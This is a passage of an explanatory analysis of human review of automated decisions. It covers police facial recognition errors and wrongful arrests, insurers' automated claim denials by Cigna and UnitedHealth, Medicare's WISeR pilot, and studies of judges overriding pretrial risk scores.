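The Met's system is now far more accurate. False alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, which draws on the Met's deployment records. Holgate and Farbey record that the Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 during July 2024. From 11 September to the end of that year, the system gave 453 alerts, none of them false.

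The latest annual report covers the year to September 2025. In that year the system scanned more than three million faces, and police made 962 arrests after its deployments. It gave ten false alerts. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes and arrested none of them.

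Officers therefore dismissed four of the ten false alerts by looking at the pictures. In the Essex study they dismissed at most 16 of 30, assuming that every alert they rejected was false. Both samples are small, and a short conversation may be a sensible way to settle a doubt, so these figures don't prove that officers have got worse at spotting false alerts. They do suggest that better software and a higher threshold account for most of the fall in wrongful stops.

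A correct alert also doesn't always lead to an arrest. At one deployment in Ilford in January 2026, the cameras saw an estimated 18,285 faces and gave 12 alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) counts all 12 as correct and records seven arrests.

The figures leave out the wanted people whom the system failed to recognise. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, researchers who commented on the High Court judgment, point out that the police delete each watchlist after use, so nobody can check independently whether an operation missed anyone. They also ask for data on who walks past the cameras. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the share of Black people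 in the crowd. If it was half, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 5% of the time, and if it was 40%, about 1% of the time.

Reviewers' training is another weak point. An ICO audit found that the Met did not refresh its training on live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that all three of the audit's urgent recommendations concern searches of old recordings. The government plans a law on police facial recognition and a regulator that could pause deployments.

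### An arrest that officers had checked

A facial recognition search of old recordings led police to Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that officers handcuffed him at his parents' home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours. The burglary was 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* dates the arrest to 8 January 2026.

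Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying the investigating officers had confirmed the match between Choudhury and the man in the footage by their "own visual assessment". Choudhury says the man looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He also says the officers who later came to interview him said they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. If so, a second look at the pictures before the arrest would probably have spared him the ten hours.

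The police admitted to him that bias in the software may have played a part. Research for the Home Office found that, at certain settings, the algorithm UK police use for such searches gave false positives for 4.0% of Asian faces, 5.5% of Black faces and 0.04% of white faces. Reviewers who are equally careful with everyone can't remove this disparity. If they wrongly confirm one in five false matches for every ethnic group, they still wrongly confirm 100 times as many Asian faces per search as white ones.

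American courts have begun to treat the missing check as a constitutional matter. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A detective had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio alleges in his complaint that department policy treated matches only as leads. The judge let the case proceed but has not decided whether the detective relied on the match alone.

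### When a second reviewer helps

As with the furniture shop's two managers, the gain from a second reviewer depends on whether the two judge independently. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, the upper end of the normal error rate, two independent reviewers will both confirm 4% of them. The shopping street described earlier produces 10 false alerts a week, or 500 in fifty weeks. One reviewer would wrongly confirm 100 of these, and two independent reviewers would both confirm 20.

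If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's verdict, follows it in a share d of cases and judges the rest alone, the pair confirms 0.2 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.2) of the false matches.

| How often the second reviewer follows the first | Share both wrongly confirm | Out of 500 false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4% | 20 |
| Half the time | 12% | 60 |
| Always | 20% | 100 |

If the second reviewer follows the first reviewer's answer half the time, one well-trained examiner with a 7% error rate would be safer than the pair and cost half as much. Howard and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to expect some following, since a person's verdict swayed their volunteers as much as a computer's did. The inexpensive remedy, as with the refund gate, is to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

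Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second does not make their errors independent if the same faces fool both of them. Suppose that 20 in every 100 false matches involve people who look so alike that every reviewer is fooled, and that the other 80 fool no one. Each reviewer then wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches, and two reviewers who never speak to each other will still both confirm the same 20.

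Shaun Thompson, one of the two people who brought the High Court case, was a near-double of this kind. In February 2024 the Met's system matched him near London Bridge with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Holgate and Farbey note that the officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Having more people compare the two faces might not have resolved the doubt. The officers let Thompson go after checking his brother's police record and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone. The Met later paid him a settlement. He and his fellow claimant lost their challenge to its revised policy in April 2026, but the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) makes clear that the judges ruled on how much discretion the policy gives officers, not on the merits of the technology.

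A witness can be a poor second reviewer for the same reason. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested Jalil Richardson after software rated him an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) could identify only one other step, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work. He spent 86 days in custody. The American Civil Liberties Union, which is suing over a similar arrest, explains that the software picks someone who resembles the culprit, and police then add other people who resemble that pick. A witness who looks for the most familiar face will tend to choose the software's candidate, so the line-up appears to confirm the software's mistake.

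Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes an arrest in Reno, Nevada, after a casino's system matched Jason Killinger with a man it had banned, although Killinger's driving licence showed another name. The police officer at the scene telephoned his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the identity, apparently without looking at either face. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened. Under Article 14(5), a casino in the EU would need two trained people to confirm the match before it acted, and a supervisor on the telephone could hardly be one of them.

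Separate judgments can be very accurate when combined afterwards. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (University of New South Wales, 2018) reports that averaging several people's answers gave near-perfect accuracy on a difficult test, and that combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy. An alert, by contrast, roughly amounts to showing the examiner the algorithm's verdict and asking for agreement.

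A second reviewer, like the shop's second manager, also rejects some valid cases. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of the correct alerts, 19% are lost instead of 10%. On the shopping street, which has about 2,000 correct alerts in fifty weeks, 180 more wanted people would walk past and there would be 80 fewer wrongful confirmations. That is probably a bad trade if a confirmation leads to a two-minute conversation in the street, but it looks much better if a confirmation leads to a night, or 86 days, in a cell.

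This is the best argument for the exception in paragraph 5, but it justifies only part of what the exception allows. An officer who has seconds before a suspect disappears into a station may reasonably speak to them before a colleague has checked the match, then wait for that separate check before making an arrest. A detective with a still from last month's burglary has time to ask a colleague and to find out where the suspect was that day. The exception doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a national law could waive the second check in both.

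## Health insurance: doctors who sign off automated denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. US insurers generally pay only for care that is medically necessary, meaning roughly that the patient's condition justifies it. They may check this before the treatment (prior authorisation), during a long stay in a nursing facility, or when the bill arrives.

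The reviewers are usually doctors who work for the insurer as medical directors. State regulators told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use medical expertise. These rules require a doctor only for denials, so software can approve a claim without anyone looking at it.

### Cigna's batches

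In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary", and one of its medical directors signed the denial letter.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 how Cigna produced denial letters. The company had a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system flagged claims that didn't match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they saw no patient records, and one described clicking through 50 denials in 10 seconds.

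According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

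Cigna could have had a nurse and then a doctor examine each claim, but former executives said that denying a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying small bills had been cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than it saved. Strictly enforcing the doctor's role would therefore probably have led Cigna to pay for the tests rather than review the claims.

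Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, argues that it stopped unneeded and sometimes harmful care, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. This is a fair defence of having a list, but it is not a reason to put a doctor's signature on the letters.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and never stops anyone from getting care, because the review happens after the treatment. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure and states that medical directors approved a denial only if they agreed with it after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

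Cigna's list of what the doctors reviewed does not mention the patient's medical records. So the two sides disagree about how long the doctors looked, but much less about what they looked at. The codes on van Terheyden's claim, like the airport driver's location traces, left out the explanation, so a longer look at them would not have helped. His own doctor could have given that explanation.

### Three million patients, two plaintiffs

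Patients insured by Cigna sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. By Cigna's account, he found nothing in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. He allowed the patients to continue with claims that Cigna breached its duty to plan members by not having a doctor decide each case, and that it broke California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition claim relies on a state statute that reserves decisions about medical necessity to licensed professionals.

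Three of the six original plaintiffs dropped out at that stage because the judge accepted that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can easily make this mistake, since a signed letter doesn't reveal how the insurer reached its decision. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on whether signing in batches was lawful.

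### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The case against UnitedHealth concerns what happens before a file reaches the doctor. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility.

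Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and other policyholders allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage.

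The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have more flexibility because they could offset a long stay with a short one, but that would not help the patient whose stay they cut.

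According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who assess each patient against Medicare's criteria and, the company states, do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use its predictions to plan patients' return home and to help choose when they check whether a patient still qualifies.

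Parts of both accounts could be true. A medical director might judge every case carefully without seeing the prediction, even if the prediction influenced which patients came up for a decision, and when. Suppose the tool expects a patient to leave on day 19, so the coordinator schedules the check for day 17. If the coordinator also has a target to meet, a borderline patient is more likely to reach a medical director that week than the next. The medical director's independence would then protect the patient less than it appears to.

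No court has decided which account is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the contract claims continue because the company's coverage documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". In this case, a court can enforce the requirement that humans decide only because the insurer promised it. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the policyholders argue that they overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. On that theory, the company would owe money even to people whose denials were correct.

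*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, which should show whether it held them to the predictions. It does not have to hand over the source code. The judge did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

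The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the policyholders until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

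### What appeals can and cannot show

The policyholders allege that about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that about 90% of those who appealed won. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, though people often repeat it as a "90% error rate". At these rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998, because nobody reviewed the other 9,980.

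A higher appeal rate narrows the range less than one might expect. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that insurers overturned more than 80% of those. Two invented insurers, each with 10,000 denials, could both produce such figures:

| | Wrong denials | Wrong denials appealed | Correct denials appealed | Total appeals | Share overturned |
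|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 1,200 | 960 | 240 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Insurer B | 8,000 | 960 | 240 | 1,200 | 80% |

At Insurer A, 12% of all denials are wrong, and most people with a good case appeal. At Insurer B, 80% are wrong, and people give up or pay for the care themselves whether or not they have a good case. The reversals show only that at least 960 denials were wrong. Patients have more reason to appeal an obvious error, which would make Insurer A the better guess. But very ill patients may be the least able to appeal, even when they have a strong case.

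A reversal also doesn't always show that the first doctor made an error. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial if they received information showing that the test was necessary. In such a case, the first doctor may have judged correctly from the codes alone, though the patient could argue that the doctor should have asked for more information. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to cover van Terheyden's test because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

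Comparing reversal rates doesn't isolate the effect of the software either. According to the newsletter, insurers reversed about 95% of appealed denials of nursing stays and 97% of appealed denials that naviHealth had processed. Both rates are alarming, but too close to show that naviHealth's tool made much difference.

To learn the error rate, an insurer or regulator would need independent doctors to decide a random sample of all denied claims again. Until then, insurers have a financial reason to rely on people not appealing. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, said that from an insurer's point of view it makes sense to deny everything and see which claims come back.

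### What the states now require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, amended the statute on which the Cigna patients rely. Under the amended law, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's tool also may not base its determination solely on a group dataset. That rule would matter for a system like nH Predict, which compares each patient with about six million others.

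SB 1120 therefore regulates what information a denial must be based on. It sets no minimum time for the review and no limit on how many cases a doctor may decide in a day. Still, an insurer would struggle to show that its doctor had considered a patient's clinical history in 1.2 seconds.

Other states have worded the rule differently. Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial, so it is open to the same arguments as the word "solely" in the GDPR. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, responds most closely to Cigna's batches. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It too lets the insurer decide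 how long the review takes.

State laws also don't cover many patients. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, as the UnitedHealth policyholders discovered, or employers' health plans that pay claims from their own funds.

### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. Since 1 January 2026, a federal pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for services such as steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI.

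The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, allows only people to refuse requests. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.

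The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests, because they receive a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). CMS tries to offset this by making them bear the cost of handling resubmissions. According to a Q&A published by Warren County, New Jersey, CMS also audits their decisions, cuts their pay for inaccurate ones and may remove a company that makes too many. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). Few doctors will implant a nerve stimulator in the hope of winning payment later, so the audits probably matter more than the appeals.

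In Texas the company approves roughly 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So about 22 of every 38 requests that fail at first are approved later. If the physicians were overruling the software, they changed the outcome more than half the time, which is far from the rubber-stamping that Cigna's critics describe. But some of the 22 may have succeeded because the requesting doctor sent better paperwork.

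Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the services in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, before and after the pilot's launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to states outside the pilot. Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A count of denials could miss part of the fall, since some doctors may have stopped making requests.

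The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Hanson, who examined letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies, cautions that they do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The letters show that the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days, when it was supposed to decide within three days. Hospitals in Washington reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme.

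Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that a clinician's sign-off does not overcome automation bias, especially under a heavy workload. The three-day deadline limits how long a company may take to decide but sets no minimum time for a clinician's review. A cap on each clinician's cases, like the workload limit that the EDPS recommends to EU institutions, would be harder to evade than a minimum review time. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months averaged about 3,000 per working day. At six minutes each, the doctor could have reviewed only 80 in an eight-hour day.

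## Judges and police officers who can overrule a risk score

In the American courts that researchers have studied most closely, bail judges may overrule a risk score for any reason, and they often do. Nobody disputes that these judges make the decision, whereas Cigna and its critics still argue about what its doctors looked at. Spanish police officers can change the computer-assigned risk level of a woman who reports domestic violence, but they reportedly keep it in about 95% of cases. If good review depends mainly on giving a person real authority, the judges should improve on the score.

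### What a pretrial score predicts

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms of the person's release before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice is mainly between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which requires one before release. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, not how likely they are to be guilty.

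Dane County's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

A court sees only some of its judges' mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a burglary, the error is on record, but if the judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The bank had the same problem with applicants it refused.

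### One county, with and without the score

A randomised trial in Dane County avoids much of this difficulty. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, updating data that Imai, Greiner and others first published on in 2023. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the score and the recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation for the other cases too, but the judge did not see it. They report that the same judge decided both kinds of case.

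| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. With the usual margin of error, the true effect lies between about 2 and 10 points. The judge set cash bail just as often with the formula as without it, but for slightly different people. A bank could run the same comparison to find out how strongly its officers rely on a score.

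To find out whether those changes helped, the researchers needed a way to count errors they could not see. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom B would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows B, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in both groups. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 do not. The judge has made 150 visible errors and B − 600 invisible ones (people who had to post cash bail needlessly), or B − 450 in total. With the score, the judge again gives signature bonds to 750 people, but 610 stay out of trouble and 140 do not. The total is now 140 + B − 610, or B − 470, which is 20 fewer errors whatever B is.

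In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Their estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. They also found no clear sign that the score helped the judge decide correctly when to depart from the recommendation. Green wants agencies to have this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and these results give them little reason to adopt this one.

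Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated how the formula would have done without a judge. Since it never decided a case alone, they could give only a range of possible results. Even so, the formula would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did and made more errors overall in predicting violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge, though it is now several generations old.

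The trial doesn't quite show that the judge predicted better than the formula. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Using the formula's recommendations would therefore lead to more needless cash bail even if it ranked people by risk exactly as well as the judge. County officials could have chosen a more lenient cut-off. The data were also interim, covering around 40% of the cases in the trial, and came from a single county.

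### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated judges' skill from their leniency. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest predicted risk of a new crime and release, with or without check-ins, for everyone else. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

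Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened had the court released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order gets the same result as the algorithm, so a judge can do better or worse only by releasing different people.

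The 80% of defendants the algorithm would release included some whom the judge had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Judges worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for the defendants below each score cut-off.

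Angelova and colleagues estimate that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if the court released everyone and 13.8% if it released only those the algorithm recommended releasing, just over 80% of defendants. At their own release rates, the judges did worse than the algorithm by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or an estimated 300 more offences a year. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than drawing names at random. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a margin of about 28 points either way.

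Of every 10,000 defendants, the judges released about 8,300, and about 1,320 of those (15.9%) missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released all 10,000, about 1,470 (14.7%) would have done so. The 1,700 they jailed would therefore have added only about 150, a rate of 9%. On these figures, the judges jailed a group that was safer than the one they released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points, and at 16.7% the jailed group's rate would have been 21%, somewhat worse than that of the released group. Releasing everyone would have increased total misconduct in either case.

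### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Luck does not explain this, because judges' performance relative to the algorithm largely persisted. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges predicted from the earlier half to be one point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

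The better judges overrode the risk score about as often as the weaker ones, so their override rate could not have identified them. Experience, gender, race, politics, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not distinguish them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but with eight traits tested, there was about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

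The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm did not use. Judges received a report with the score, a description of the charges, the defendant's address and sometimes notes from court staff, for instance about mental illness. The researchers built a second algorithm that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the first. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the other facts in the report had helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the same kind of facts had made their decisions more erratic.

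For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings that court staff had noted. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although judges can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case.

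The weaker judges also relied more on money bail. If a judge sets the same $500 deposit for everyone, a man with savings can go home even if he is likely to miss court. A cleaner who can't afford the deposit stays in jail even if she is likely to appear. The better judges more often set conditions such as counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, they also reported paying more attention to defendants' finances, mental health and drug use, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

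Both groups of judges had the same reports, so inconsistency seems to explain more of the poor results than a lack of information does. Bias probably contributes, given what the weaker judges said about race. The defendants whom judges jailed against the algorithm's recommendation were also more often non-white, but they had longer criminal records, so that comparison alone does not establish bias.

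The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its best judges and let only them overrule the score. Instead, Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching all judges which additional facts matter. They did not test such training, and warnings did little to help reviewers in earlier experiments.

### Old habits and the fear of blame

Judges can use a risk score differently once it is no longer new. After Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). The increase was larger for people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

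Most of the change in the first few months did not last, so an evaluation done then would have overstated the tool's lasting effect. Kentucky's judges could still ignore the score, and they did so more often over time. Whether their overrides did harm depends on which defendants they chose, as with the 62 judges, and the release rate alone does not show that.

Fear of blame may explain part of this pattern. Newspapers may report that a judge released a man who then attacked somebody, but they won't report that a judge needlessly jailed a harmless man. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistaken release when they can point to the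 recommendation.

Judges facing re-election behave in a way that fits this interpretation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before a competitive election, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Public scrutiny made the judges defer more to the algorithm's harsher advice, with little change in misconduct rates.

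A recommendation can protect a judge who wants to release a defendant, but the protection seems to weaken when voters are watching. A state that wants judges to follow lenient recommendations could therefore say publicly that judges who do so have done their job, even when a defendant reoffends.

### Accuracy is not a judge's only aim

At bail hearings in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. The judges were told explicitly that they may not pursue other aims, such as punishing a defendant who does not admit guilt. At sentencing, judges may weigh several aims at once, so a judge could reasonably object that the job involves more than predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method would not work there.

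Even within that aim, judges might reasonably care more about violence than about a missed court date. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only violent crimes, and again with each offence weighted by its estimated cost to society. The results were similar, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm on the weighted measure. They also checked whether the less accurate judges had given up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, but the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too.

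The weight given to each error matters more in Wisconsin, because most of the formula's errors there were needless cash bails. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad a needless cash bail would have to be, relative to an offence that bail might have prevented, for the judge to be clearly better than the formula. For violent crime the threshold was 0.35, so the judge was clearly better unless preventing one violent crime justified about three or more needless cash bails. For missed court dates it was 1.63, so the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail is considered considerably worse than a missed hearing. Below these thresholds, the data were inconclusive. The formula was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

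Another argument, from dignity, is that a person's liberty should depend on someone who has listened to them. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from the report before the hearing, which the defendant joined by video from jail. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. A court that wanted to respect defendants could give them longer hearings whether or not it limited overrides.

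The better judges are a stronger argument for discretion because they used facts that the scores left out and, as a result, released people who posed less risk. To try to keep that benefit, courts could ask judges who overrule a score to write down which fact outside the algorithm's data led them to do so. An out-of-state address would look like a weak reason. But a judge could still decide first and find a respectable fact afterwards, as with other written reasons.

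### Spain: the officers who rarely changed the score

In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner, a police officer asks her questions and enters her answers into a system called VioGén. The system assigns a risk level, which the officer can change, and the level determines what protection she gets.

Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, published the 95% figure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), but took it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The figure means that the computer's risk level stayed unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas also describes it as 95% of officers choosing not to change the level, which is a different claim. According to a summary of the audit on the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk in only 5% of cases, and in fewer when they felt overworked. Eticas had no access to the ministry's data and acknowledges that the women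 and lawyers it consulted were not a representative sample.

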